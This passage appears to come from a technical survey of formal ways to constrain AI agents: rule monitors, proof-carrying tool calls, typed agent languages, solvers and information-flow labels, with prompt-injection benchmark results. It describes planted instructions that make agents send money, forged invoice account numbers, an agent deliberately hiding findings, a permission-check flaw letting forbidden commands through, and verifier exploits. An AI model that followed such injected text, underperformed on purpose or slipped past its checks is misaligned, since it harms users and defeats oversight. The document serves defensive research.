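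Permitted steps can also add up to harm. One agent in the banking tests followed a planted instruction and sent $40,000 in four instalments of $10,000, although the user had only asked a question. Each instalment went to someone in the transaction history, so the rules allowed it. A limit on the monthly total would have stopped this, and a rule writer who foresees the problem can add one. It is much harder to write a rule when what adds up isn't a number. An agent might send a competitor a company's costs in one email and its delivery dates in another, which together could reveal the company's planned bid for a contract.

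Other harms come from the content of permitted work. For example, an agent allowed to edit a program can introduce a fault. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs in one of their test suites and 22.1% in the other would need a language model to inspect the content, and they conclude that no formal monitor could handle these runs alone.

An agent could also do its work badly on purpose. For example, an agent asked to look for faults in a company's payment software could drop every promising lead and report that it found nothing.

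A rule on actions would probably miss this, because the agent may edit files, run tests and give up on an approach, just as an honest agent does. Sistla and colleagues explain that a runtime monitor can enforce that something bad never happens, but not that something good eventually does. For example, an agent that never pays Hartley still obeys the payment rule. Grading the finished work can help, but honest agents also fail at difficult tasks, so a single poor result would be weak evidence of bad intent.

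### What incomplete rules can still prevent

A policy that misses all of these harms can still rule out the worst ones. Suppose Hartley's customer keeps the payment rule, forbids the agent to add payees, and limits payments made without asking to £1,000 a month in total. Without the user's agreement, the agent can then misspend at most £1,000 a month, and only on payments to payees the user has already approved. This limit holds whether the agent misread an invoice, followed a planted instruction or meant to do harm.

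The banking tests of NOMOS support this. The attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without the gate and in none of 288 cases with it, although the agent tried to carry out the attacker's instruction in 122 of those cases. In eight cases, the agent sent unrequested payments, totaling $710, to people already in the transaction history. Three rules were enough to stop direct payments in nine kinds of attack, since seven of the nine needed a payment to an unfamiliar account. Attackers who falsely claimed that the user had approved the payment did no better.

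These attacks could only change text that the agent read. A real attacker might first send the user a small payment to appear in the transaction history as a familiar name. A list that the user maintains by hand would prevent that, but it takes more work.

Incomplete rules are easiest to defend when people can describe the worst outcomes as actions, such as paying a stranger, deleting backups or publishing customer records. They are harder to defend in a laboratory that relies on agents for safety research, where one of the worst outcomes may be a plausible report that is wrong. The laboratory can forbid the agent to leak the report or tamper with its monitors, but someone still has to check whether the research is sound.

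## What can be proved about a program before it runs

Suppose Hartley's customer is happy with the rule that the agent may not pay £500 or more without asking. A static check must determine from a program's text whether any run could break that rule. This is easy for many programs, but no method works for every program.

### Rice's theorem

Consider a program of two lines:

```
run(other_program)
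pay(payee=address_book("Hartley Plumbing"), amount=600)
```

If `other_program` makes no payments itself, these lines break the rule if `other_program` finishes and obey it otherwise. A checker that always gave the right answer for code like this could determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result, now known as Rice's theorem. It covers any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack, such as "never pays £500 or more". For any such property, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program has it.

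The theorem only rules out a checker that is right about every program, so a sound check is still possible if it rejects any program it can't verify. It would reject the two lines above even when `other_program` runs forever, but that would hardly matter. Compilers for typed languages have worked this way for decades.

False rejections also matter less when an agent writes the code. A developer has to rework a rejected program by hand, but an agent can write another in seconds. In *Return of the Theorem*, the programming-language designer Erik Meijer (2026) would refuse any agent action that nobody can prove safe, because letting a harmful action through is usually worse than refusing a harmless one. He contrasts this with criminal courts, which presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one.

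The other way to avoid the theorem's limits is to restrict the language, as with Pérez-Acle's result about rulebooks. If a program has no loops or calls to arbitrary code, every path through it ends. Some questions are still hard, for example when a program multiplies several unknown whole numbers. A checker that runs out of time on such a program has to reject it.

Python is a poor starting point for proving things about a program before it runs. Meijer points out that importing a module runs code, which could change what addition does in the rest of the program. Young and Bjørner (2026) say in *How to train your program verifier* that verification tools usually avoid Python because of its complexity, though they built a verifier for it.

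### Programs that come with a proof

Computers ran code from untrusted sources long before AI agents existed. In 1997 George Necula described proof-carrying code, in which whoever produces a program must also supply a formal proof that it is safe. The receiver publishes the safety rules, works out from the program's text what needs proving, and checks the proof step by step. If someone alters the program on the way, the receiver rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered program, in which case that program is safe too.

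Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In an early experiment, Necula and Peter Lee attached proofs to small programs that filter network traffic, and checking each program's proof took one to three milliseconds. Meijer compares the difference to sudoku, where solving a grid can take a long search but anyone can quickly check a completed one.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea to each of an agent's tool calls. In its example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family with a budget of €2,000, including fees. With each booking, the agent must submit a proof that the total will stay within the budget for every outcome the booking service's description allows. A program called the Airlock works out the statement to prove, checks the proof, and makes the booking only if the proof is correct.

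The agent in the example tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, although nobody has rated the hotel as the contract requires. Later, a planted email tells it to send the family's passport to a stranger. The Airlock blocks both calls because no valid proof exists for either, though it doesn't detect the bad motive or the attack. It checks only one step at a time, so an agent could spend €1,900 on the first two nights without breaking the contract and then be unable to afford the third.

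*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) is also modeled on proof-carrying code, but its agent supplies only a description of its action in a fixed format, and a solver on the receiving side does the proving. This is simpler for the agent, but the receiver has to trust a larger piece of software.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux lets people load small programs into its kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic or record what the machine is doing. These eBPF programs run with the kernel's privileges, so a stray memory access could crash the machine or expose another user's data. The programs come without proofs, so a component called the verifier follows the possible paths through each one, tracks the range of values each variable can hold, and rejects the program if any memory access could fall outside the permitted area.

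For example, a program might read a number from a network packet and use it to choose from a table of 16 entries. The verifier rejects this program because the number could be 200. If the programmer adds a test that the number is below 16, the program passes.

The verifier also rejects some safe programs. A compiler may rearrange the code so that the test applies to one copy of the number and the table lookup uses another, and the verifier can fail to link the two. It also rejects programs that take too many steps to analyse. Developers often have to rewrite correct code until it passes.

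The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier has accepted unsafe programs. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul found that it miscalculated the range of a value after certain 32-bit operations. A program could therefore read and write the kernel's memory using a number that the verifier had recorded as harmless. Paul used this in a hacking contest to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary account. Researchers later found similar errors, and many Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs by default.

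Checking untrusted programs before they run is practical enough for everyday use, but people have sometimes deliberately defeated the checkers. An agent that can submit as many programs as it likes, and gets an error message whenever one is rejected, is well placed to do the same. A proof checker has less for the agent to exploit, because it only has to confirm each step of a proof it is given.

### Type checking an agent's program

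A type checker labels each expression in a program with a type, such as "text" or "whole number", and rejects programs that combine types wrongly. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou and colleagues also use types to record where data came from and what a program may do to the outside world. In their system, Elba, the agent writes programs in Haskell using a small library that a developer has prepared. For the bibliography agent described earlier, which may include only entries from DBLP, a simplified library looks like this:

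```
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

Each line gives an operation's name, what it takes and what it returns. A DOI is a paper's permanent identifier, and a `Trusted Bib` is a bibliography entry from DBLP. The library hides the constructor, the function that turns ordinary text into a `Trusted Bib`, so the agent can't make a trusted entry from text it has invented and has to get one from `dblpFetchBib`.

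`BibIO` marks a program that affects the outside world only through these three operations. Haskell's ordinary operations for files and networks carry the mark `IO` instead, and a program that contains an `IO` step must be `IO` as a whole. The developer requires the agent's program to be `BibIO`. Suppose the agent tries to write an invented entry directly:

```
writeFile "references.bib" "@article{...}"
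```

`writeFile` is an `IO` operation, so the type checker rejects the program before any of it runs. Elba sends the error message back to the model, which tries again. When Zhou and colleagues ran Elba on AgentDojo's team-chat tasks as part of an experiment on prompt injection, the models averaged 0.13 retries per run and reached the retry limit in 7 of 2,688 runs.

Haskell has a few functions that can make an `IO` step look like a harmless calculation, so an agent's code has to be written in Safe Haskell, a restricted version of the language that forbids them.

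On 100 bibliography tasks, an ordinary agent with web search gave the wrong authors, year or DOI in 19 of 1,002 citations, while Elba made no such errors in 925. Some of that difference comes from copying entries out of a database instead of writing them from memory, and a single tool that fetches and saves an entry would give the same benefit. The types don't ensure that the papers are relevant to the topic.

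#### Sub-agents and file access

An agent often needs to see one result before deciding what to do next. In Elba, it can write a program that runs a search and then calls another agent with the first result. That call is inside a `BibIO` program, so the sub-agent's program must be `BibIO` too. A parent can give its sub-agent a stricter type, such as one that allows only calculation, but not a looser one.

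Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents this way. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that asks the model for code, type-checks it and runs it. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found no study that offered a sound check in advance for plans that an agent assembles as it goes, a gap this result partly fills. The whole plan isn't known at the start, but before running each part, Elba checks it against limits the developer has already set.

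For file access, Elba uses tokens. The developer gives the agent a `Path` token for one folder, and the agent can narrow it to a file inside:

```
readRIO (root // "input.txt")
```

Here `root` is the token and `//` narrows it. If the agent writes `readRIO "/etc/passwd"`, the type checker rejects the program because plain text isn't a token. But `root // "../secrets.txt"` has the right type, and whether it leads outside the folder can depend on links on the disk. So `//` follows those links when the program runs and rejects any path that leaves the folder.

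This is more reliable than matching commands against a list of forbidden patterns, because every way of reading a file in Elba requires a token. In March 2026, a fault in Claude Code let some forbidden commands through when they followed a permitted one on the same line, because the program compared only the first command with its list. A rule against opening a file with one command also doesn't stop an agent from opening it with a short Python script.

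#### Capabilities in Scala

Odersky and colleagues use types to stop an agent's program from leaking secrets. A capability is a value that a program must hold in order to do something, such as a handle for writing to a file. In their version of Scala, the type of each piece of code records which capabilities it can use. Secret data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`, and the agent can work on the contents only through code that uses no capabilities at all:

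```
secret.map(s => s.length)                     // accepted
secret.map(s => { f.write(s); s.length })     // rejected
```

Both lines calculate the length of a secret text. The second also writes the text to the file `f`, so its type includes `f` and the compiler rejects that line. A sandbox could miss this leak if it lets the agent read the secret and write to `f`. If the agent prints a wrapped secret, the user sees the contents but the agent sees only a placeholder.

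With the wrapper, no secret reached the agent's output in 131 tests on each of two models. The tests included planted instructions and users who openly asked for passwords. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of the tests and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. In the 11 tests where the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone in authority, MiniMax without the wrapper revealed them 8 times.

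Agents performed about as well when they wrote in the stricter language. Three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher on customer-service tasks in typed Scala than with ordinary tool calls. MiniMax did slightly worse at fixing software faults, scoring 41.7% compared with 43.3%.

The types don't stop the agent from calculating the wrong answer. They also don't detect indirect signals, such as code that runs longer when a secret has a certain value. If the program starts another program outside Scala, the types can't control what the other program does.

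### Asking a solver for a bad run

Types like these could restrict the agent to payees from the address book, but they can't compare an amount with £500. A solver such as Z3, which Google's tool uses on policies, can make that comparison. The checker translates the program into conditions and adds one that is true exactly when the program breaks the rule. Any solution describes a run that breaks the rule, so if the solver proves there is no solution, no run can break it.

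In the table below, *a* is the amount that leaves the account. The first program is the original Hartley program, and the second is the version that uses the price before tax. The third splits the bill into labour and parts, and a simple checker would wrongly reject it.

| When the program pays, and how much | Conditions for a payment of £500 or more | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|
| If the total *t* is under £500, pays *t* | *t* < 500, *a* = *t*, *a* ≥ 500 | No solution, so it passes |
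| If the net price *n* is under £500, pays *n* plus 20% tax | *n* < 500, *a* = 1.2*n*, *a* ≥ 500 | *n* = 450, *a* = 540, so it fails |
| If labour *l* and parts *p* are each under £250, pays both | *l* < 250, *p* < 250, *a* = *l* + *p*, *a* ≥ 500 | No solution, so it passes |

The letter *t* stands for any total, so the result for the first program covers every invoice Hartley could send. The answer for the second program gives the agent an example to learn from, and the agent can fix the program by comparing the amount after tax with £500.

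A solver can check several payments against a spending limit by adding them up. In one example from ClauZ3, an open-source experiment that uses Z3 to check agents' Python programs, the limit is 5. A program that withdraws 2 and then 3 passes the check, while a program that withdraws 2 and then 4 fails it before either withdrawal happens. In ClauZ3's main example, the agent pays a card bill with the smaller of the balance and $500, and the solver confirms that the payment can't exceed $500. But the proof covers one run of one program, so an agent that runs it twice could spend $1,000.

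ClauZ3 has the agent state what its program guarantees, such as "emails only bob@example.com". The user approves that statement without reading the code. The statement is probably easier to judge than a script, but ClauZ3's *FAQ* warns that an agent under someone else's influence can still offer a guarantee that is true but too weak. The user would have to notice what the guarantee leaves out.

#### Whole workflows

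*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) proposes that an agent write its whole workflow before it reads any data, and that a checker then examine every step. For example, a user might ask for a summary of their emails, and the agent might write a workflow that also sends the summary to an outside address. If the policy forbids sending email contents to outside addresses, the checker can find that path and reject the workflow before the agent fetches any emails.

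The checker also needs a specification of what the workflow must not change. Meijer describes a user who asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. A workflow that deletes every text file meets this requirement, since those two files are gone. Someone has to rule it out by adding a frame condition, which requires everything else to stay as it was. Likewise, a program that pays everyone in the address book satisfies "pay Hartley" unless a frame condition excludes the other payments.

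Some steps in a workflow may call a language model, whose answer a solver cannot predict. In an example from *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026), a script calls a model to read a message, work out half of a lunch bill, and pay it. Nothing in the script limits the model's answer, so the checker warns that the payment may exceed the user's limit. Comparing the amount with the limit before payment prevents this, but the model could still give a wrong amount that is below the limit.

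For workflows made mostly of such steps, a checker can still examine the order in which they may occur. *Agentproof* (2026) presents a tool that can check, for example, whether a workflow can reach a destructive operation without human review. The check takes less than a second on workflows of up to 5,000 steps. The tool doesn't prove anything about what the model writes.

#### A test on customer-service tasks

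*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested whole-plan checking on customer-service and file-handling tasks. A language model writes a plan with branches, and Dafny, an automatic program verifier, tries to prove that every path obeys the policy and that the plan can't get stuck. In one example, the agent plans to cancel a flight reservation if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours. The policy also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip. The plan omits this check, so Dafny rejects it before the agent contacts the airline's system.

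Short plans are easier to verify. When the model could reuse smaller plans that had already passed, such as one for refunds, 65 of 68 plans passed within the permitted number of attempts, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything from scratch.

Checking the plan alone prevented few violations. On 50 airline tasks, the number fell from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. With the reusable plans added, the numbers were 12 and 22, respectively. The number reached zero only when He and colleagues added a monitor that checked each call as it happened. The agent used the plan as guidance and could depart from it, which probably explains most of the violations that remained without the monitor, since nearly all the plans had passed the check by then.

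ClauZ3's *Effect IR* warns about the same weakness. If the checker approves an agent's description of what it will do, the proof doesn't cover what the agent actually runs. Elba avoids this by running the same program it type-checks. Soteria has an optional strict mode that allows only the steps in the plan.

With the monitor in place, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best of the other methods. Plans therefore seem to help with completing tasks as well as checking them. The benefit was smaller on the file-handling tasks, where the model completed 18.6% with Soteria and 30.2% with no safeguards, although most of the successes without safeguards involved violations. The researchers counted violations of the same formal rules that the monitor enforces, so the perfect record on violations means less than it appears to. They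 also corrected and added some rules while auditing the results.

### What a proof takes on trust

A proof that the Hartley program can't pay £500 or more depends on software and descriptions that the proof itself doesn't cover. One is the checker, where an error can let unsafe programs through while everything appears to work, as happened with the eBPF verifier. Researchers have produced machine-checked proofs for the core of Scala's capability types, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that the restricted language their agents use provides every guarantee claimed for it.

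In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove security theorems in Lean about the actual program that runs their agents. They also describe how a guarantee can fail because of code outside the part it covers. In an earlier system, the software that tracked secrets ran inside an ordinary, unprotected loop that retried blocked programs. A program could arrange to be blocked only if a certain bit of the secret was 1, so code outside the tracked part could learn the secret one bit at a time.

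The library behind each operation matters just as much. A type checker confirms that the agent passes a token to `readRIO`, but it doesn't check whether the library handles links on the disk correctly. If the library misses one kind of link, programs could pass the check and still read files outside the folder. Odersky and colleagues keep the shared part of their library to about 1,000 lines, which a few people could realistically review. Some library code needs features that the agent's language forbids, and its programmers have to mark that code as safe on their own authority.

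The hardest thing to verify may be the description of what each tool does. Ciliberto and colleagues state the requirement for a call exactly. Write D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) if, according to the tool's description, a call with input *i* in state *s* can lead to state *s*′. Write C(*s*′) if *s*′ satisfies the contract. The agent must prove that

for every *s*′, if D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) then C(*s*′).

D comes from a person's description of the tool, and the real tool may behave differently. Suppose the person describes `pay` as taking the stated amount from the account, but the bank adds a £3 fee for urgent payments. The Hartley program would pass the check, and an urgent invoice for £499 would cost the customer £502. The solver's result would still be correct, because the conditions it received have no solution.

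A language model used as a step in a workflow is especially hard to describe accurately. *Lean4Agent* (2026) checks that each step has what it needs before it begins, but assumes that a model given the right input can produce output that meets its specification. If the model misreads Hartley's invoice, that assumption fails and the proof about the workflow no longer applies.

Software can compare a tool's results with the tool's description as the agent works. He et al. do this after every call and stop the agent if the results don't match the description, because the rest of the plan may depend on a false assumption. In the bank fee example, this would protect the next payment, but the extra £3 would already have left the account.

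## Handling data the program has not yet read

Suppose that Hartley is a new supplier who isn't in the user's address book yet, so the program has to take the account number from the email that contains the bill:

```
1  email   = find_email(sender="Hartley Plumbing", month="2026-09")
2  total   = extract(email, "total including VAT", number)
3  account = extract(email, "account to pay", text)
4  if total < 500:
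5      pay(account=account, amount=total)
```

Here `extract` uses a language model to find a value in a text. The program is a fair translation of the request. A solver can still prove that the program never pays £500 or more, but if a thief forged the email, line 5 sends the money to the thief.

Checking the form of the value doesn't help, because the thief's account number is also a valid account number. Seip and colleagues wrote 78 tasks with this kind of attack for agents that use the screen. In some of them, the user wants to install an add-on for a text editor, and the top answer on a forum links to a malicious copy, with fake replies to back it up.

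### Control flow and data flow

A program's control flow is which operations run and in what order. Its data flow is which values reach those operations. An email that tells the agent to forward the user's inbox to a stranger is an attack on control flow, since it tries to add an operation. A false account number is an attack on data flow, since it changes a value that an operation uses without changing which operations run.

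An ordinary agent is open to both attacks because the email's text is in its context when it chooses its next action. If the agent writes the whole program before anything opens the email, no wording in the email can add a sixth line. The email can still determine where the money goes and, by giving a total above or below £500, whether line 5 runs.

In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison described a design based on this idea, usually called the dual-LLM pattern. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and the list of available operations, and writes the program. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values, but it can't call any tools. The planner refers to those values by name, as with `total` and `account` above, without receiving their contents. If the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the worst the quarantined model can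 do is return a wrong value.

Garby and colleagues sorted the attacks in AgentDojo's banking tests by whether this design alone should stop them. The tests pair 16 user tasks with nine attacks, for 144 combinations. In 97, the attack needs an operation that would never appear in a program for the user's task, such as a payment when the user only wanted a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, a program for the user's task could also carry out the attack, so something else has to stop it.

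The design also fails if the planner writes a program that is too general. One task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. An agent that Garby and colleagues tested without policy checks wrote a small interpreter that read the file's instructions and had a case for each tool. Whoever wrote the file therefore chose the agent's actions, even though the planner had written the program in advance. Two attacks that the design should have stopped succeeded this way.

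### Labels that follow the data

An information-flow label is a mark attached to data that records where it came from or who may see it. FORGE's `Tainted` and Tether's "sensitive" are examples. In the simplest scheme for origins, data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything computed from several values takes the most restrictive of their labels. If *z* is computed from *x* and *y*, then

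label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*), where T ⊔ U = U.

The symbol ⊔ is called a join. A policy then lists the labels that each operation accepts. In Garby and colleagues' banking policy, for example, the recipient of a payment must be trusted. With that rule, the program above runs as follows:

| Line | What happens | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program fetches an email from outside | `email` is untrusted |
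| 2 | The quarantined model reads the total from the email | `total` is untrusted |
| 3 | The quarantined model reads the account from the email | `account` is untrusted |
| 4 | The program compares the total with 500 | The yes-or-no answer is untrusted |
| 5 | `pay` requires a trusted account | The monitor refuses the payment |

The monitor refuses the payment even if the email is genuine, because a label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. If Hartley is already in the address book, the agent can replace line 3 with `account = address_book("Hartley Plumbing")`, which gives a trusted account. The amount is still untrusted, but the rule on recipients doesn't cover amounts, and line 4 keeps it below £500.

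Secrecy labels work in a similar way. A label can be the set of people allowed to read the data, and the join of two labels keeps only the people in both sets. Suppose the customer and their accountant may read the bank statement, while the customer, the accountant and Hartley may read the invoice. A message that uses both documents may then go to the accountant but not to Hartley.

In this example, a checker could refuse the program before it runs, because every email is untrusted and the labels can be worked out from the program's text. If the label depends on who sent the email, nobody knows it until the email arrives. The three systems below check labels while the agent is working, so a program with two payments could make the first payment and then stop at the second.

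### Planning step by step with Fides

A planner that must write the whole program first can't change its approach after seeing a result. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, which keeps the usual loop of acting and looking at the result but adds labels to it. The planner's conversation has its own label, so if the planner reads one untrusted email, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy then blocks actions such as payments.

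Fides hides untrusted results from the planner. Suppose the user wants their last three emails summarised and the summary sent to a colleague. Fides stores the emails under a name such as `#read_emails_0`, and the planner has the quarantined model summarise them. The planner then sends the summary, also by name, without reading it. The decision to send the message and the choice of recipient are both based on trusted data. An email could still cause the quarantined model to write an empty summary, which this policy allows.

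The planner sometimes needs to know something about the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, before it creates a calendar event. It can ask the quarantined model and allow only "yes" or "no" as the answer. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may accept such an answer even in a decision to act, because it carries one bit of information and leaves no room for an instruction. For the invoice, the planner could ask whether the total is under £500.

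Even one bit can matter a lot if it determines whether a payment goes through. Limiting the size of the answer stops an attacker from giving new orders, but someone still has to judge whether both possible answers are safe.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo using the 2024 model GPT-4o. The attack counts below cover all four areas of the benchmark and leave out cases the benchmark misjudged. The task figures are for runs without attacks.

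| Agent | Successful attacks | Banking tasks completed | Team-chat tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, no label checks | 21 | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides with label checks | 0 | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding the data stopped most attacks, but the checks were needed to stop the rest, since the planner can choose to open a hidden value. Part of the drop in task completion came from the model's poor handling of hidden values. Fides with checks completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a model better at reasoning.

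The zeros also depend on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. That is a fair way to test the mechanism, but someone labelling a real mailbox doesn't know which fields an attacker will use.

### What noninterference means

Even when the account comes from the address book, whoever wrote the email influences the Hartley payment, because the total they wrote determines whether line 5 runs. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. In an explicit flow, the program copies the value or computes with it directly. Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee about secrets that covers only explicit flows. They argue that covering implicit flows too would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read a secret could then do hardly anything that outsiders can see.

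Implicit flows can leak secrets in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose the balance of an account is secret:

```
rich = True
poor = True
if balance > 10000:
    poor = False
if poor:
    rich = False
```

If the balance is above £10,000, `poor` becomes false and gets the label "secret". The last line then doesn't run, so `rich` stays true and "public". If the balance is lower, `poor` stays true and public, and the last line sets `rich` to false, also public. Either way, `rich` reveals whether the balance is above £10,000, and its label allows anyone to see it. The computer scientist J. S. Fenton described the original version of this puzzle in 1974, and Garby and colleagues found the same flaw in a recent system for agents.

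Noninterference means that if a program runs twice and only the untrusted data differs, everything in the outcome not labeled "untrusted" must be the same both times. For secrets, it means that changing a secret must leave everything public unchanged.

Garby and colleagues prove a version of this for LLMbda, a small programming language in which a program can prompt a language model, run the code the model writes, and test labels. The proof, checked in Lean, covers every program in the language. In LLMbda, the state a program can change is its conversation with the model. The interpreter stops any program that tries to add to a public conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret, which prevents leaks like the one above.

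The theorem has to allow for two complications. A language model's answers are partly random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of outcomes instead of single outcomes. It also lets untrusted data affect whether a run finishes at all, since the interpreter may block it. Garby and colleagues show how little this exception gives away. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the probabilities that the two runs don't finish, the distance between their distributions of visible outcomes is at most

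(*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2.

If each run has a 2% chance of not finishing, the probability of any particular trusted result can differ between runs by at most two percentage points.

Under these rules, even the version of the Hartley program that uses the address book would fail. Everything computed inside the branch on line 4 counts as untrusted, including the account, because the email's author could influence whether the program ran that branch. The programmer has to write `endorse`, which relabels the yes-or-no answer as trusted. A reviewer can find each place where the program relies on outside data by searching for that word. Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsing untrusted data can never expose a secret, whatever the attacker writes.

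An attacker gains little by getting the model to generate code that calls `endorse`. Code that came from untrusted text runs as untrusted, and `endorse` can't make a result more trusted than the code that produced it. The danger is that a planner that the attacker hasn't influenced will endorse too much.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda. It tries out its program on invented bank data before writing the final version, because an error message from a run on real data could carry untrusted text into the next attempt. In AgentDojo's banking tests, with three models, Randori completed 65% to 75% of tasks without an attack, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

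In both of those cases, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planner had endorsed what the file said. This attack fails if the agent cannot endorse data, but removing that ability reduced the number of completed tasks from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

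### The cost of policies in completed tasks

Zhou and colleagues, who built the typed system Elba, measured this trade-off on AgentDojo's team-chat tasks. They used an existing Haskell library to attach labels. Under their policy, a model that reads untrusted data drops to the privileges of the data's source. A sub-agent that has read a web page can therefore still use tools, but only in ways the page's author would be allowed to. Haskell's type checker doesn't check these labels, so a violation causes an error while the program runs.

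The benchmark's ordinary attacks were too weak to test the policy, because all four models resisted all 105 combinations of task and attack even without it. Zhou and colleagues did not find this very reassuring, since OpenAI's automated attack system had consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5, a newer model than the GPT-5.4 they tested.

They therefore simulated a worst case. Whenever a sub-agent received data containing the benchmark's attack marker, they deleted the sub-agent's real task and left only the data, so the attacker's text became its instructions. They ran each of the 105 combinations seven times, for a total of 735 runs per model.

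| Model | Attacks resisted, policies on | Attacks resisted, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT-5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

With the policies on, no attack succeeded even though the sub-agents followed the attacker's instructions. The benchmark's script counted 29 runs as successful attacks because the agent opened a certain web address, but Zhou and colleagues reviewed them all and found that nothing had leaked.

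This result is stronger evidence than a model's good record at ignoring attacks, because it doesn't depend on the model detecting them. But the attackers had five fixed goals and didn't adapt to the policy, so the experiment doesn't test whether the policy forbids everything it should.

The policies also reduced the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%, depending on the model.

The number of tasks an agent can complete under these checks depends partly on its design. Zhou and colleagues compared Elba with CaMeL, an earlier system whose planner writes a single program before reading any data. On the 21 tasks without attacks, Elba completed 8 to 10 with its policies on, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. Much of the difference is probably because Elba can write further programs after seeing results. Elba also took about three times as long to run. With so few tasks, the size of the gap is uncertain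 for any one model.

### When the instructions are in the data

The rest of the cost comes from the tasks themselves. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, divides requests into three kinds by how much they leave to outside content:

- The request specifies everything, as in "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street".
- The request names the action but leaves a value open, as in "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt".
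- The request leaves the action itself open, as when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address.

Defences were less effective when the request specified less of the task. If the request is to carry out a to-do list, for example, the planner can't write a useful program in advance because it doesn't know which operations the list will require.

In a related test, Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of actions and final response would be right whatever the data turns out to be. By their count, 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its team-chat tasks are data-dependent, compared with 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the office tasks. Many of the banking tasks that Fides failed required it to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The policy blocked the resulting payments, as Costa and colleagues intended.

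An agent can handle some of these requests by using the untrusted text only to choose from a short, fixed list of actions. In one example from Costa and colleagues, the quarantined model reads an email and chooses whether to schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward the email. Whoever wrote the email can cause the model to choose the wrong action but can't add a new one. The list has to leave out anything the user wouldn't want a stranger to trigger, and even forwarding an email could be too risky if the stranger also chooses the recipient.

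A menu doesn't help much when the data is supposed to change what the agent is allowed to do. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) points out that agents on long jobs learn things that should change their course, such as that an approval has arrived or an authorisation has expired. An attacker can fake such information without giving any orders. One test email says that the company's contracting rules already authorise the assistant to send acknowledgements. With labels, this claim remains untrusted and authorises nothing, but so does a genuine approval that arrives by email. The company would need to send approvals through a channel that the agent can trust.

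Security is hard to define for such a task because the user has asked the agent to let someone else's text direct it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes comparing the agent with a reference agent. The agent counts as secure if an injection lets an attacker learn no more than the reference agent would already have leaked. This definition separates what an attack leaks from what the task would leak anyway, but it covers only the user's data and would not by itself determine whom the agent should pay.

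### Using labels to decide when to ask

When labels block an action, the agent can ask the user instead of giving up. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier tests made label systems look worse than they are. Those tests counted a blocked action as a failure, but ignored that the agents used for comparison would in practice have to ask for approval before every risky step. Kolluri and colleagues propose also counting how often each agent has to ask the user.

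Prudentia's designers tested four agents on AgentDojo using OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model. The first agent asked for approval before every action with consequences, and the others asked only when an action failed a label check. Prudentia builds on Fides and also gives the planner the labels and rules, so the planner can look for a plan that won't break them.

| Agent | Approvals needed over all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
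|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and Fides 36.8, although Fides completed slightly more tasks overall (75.7% compared with 73.2%).

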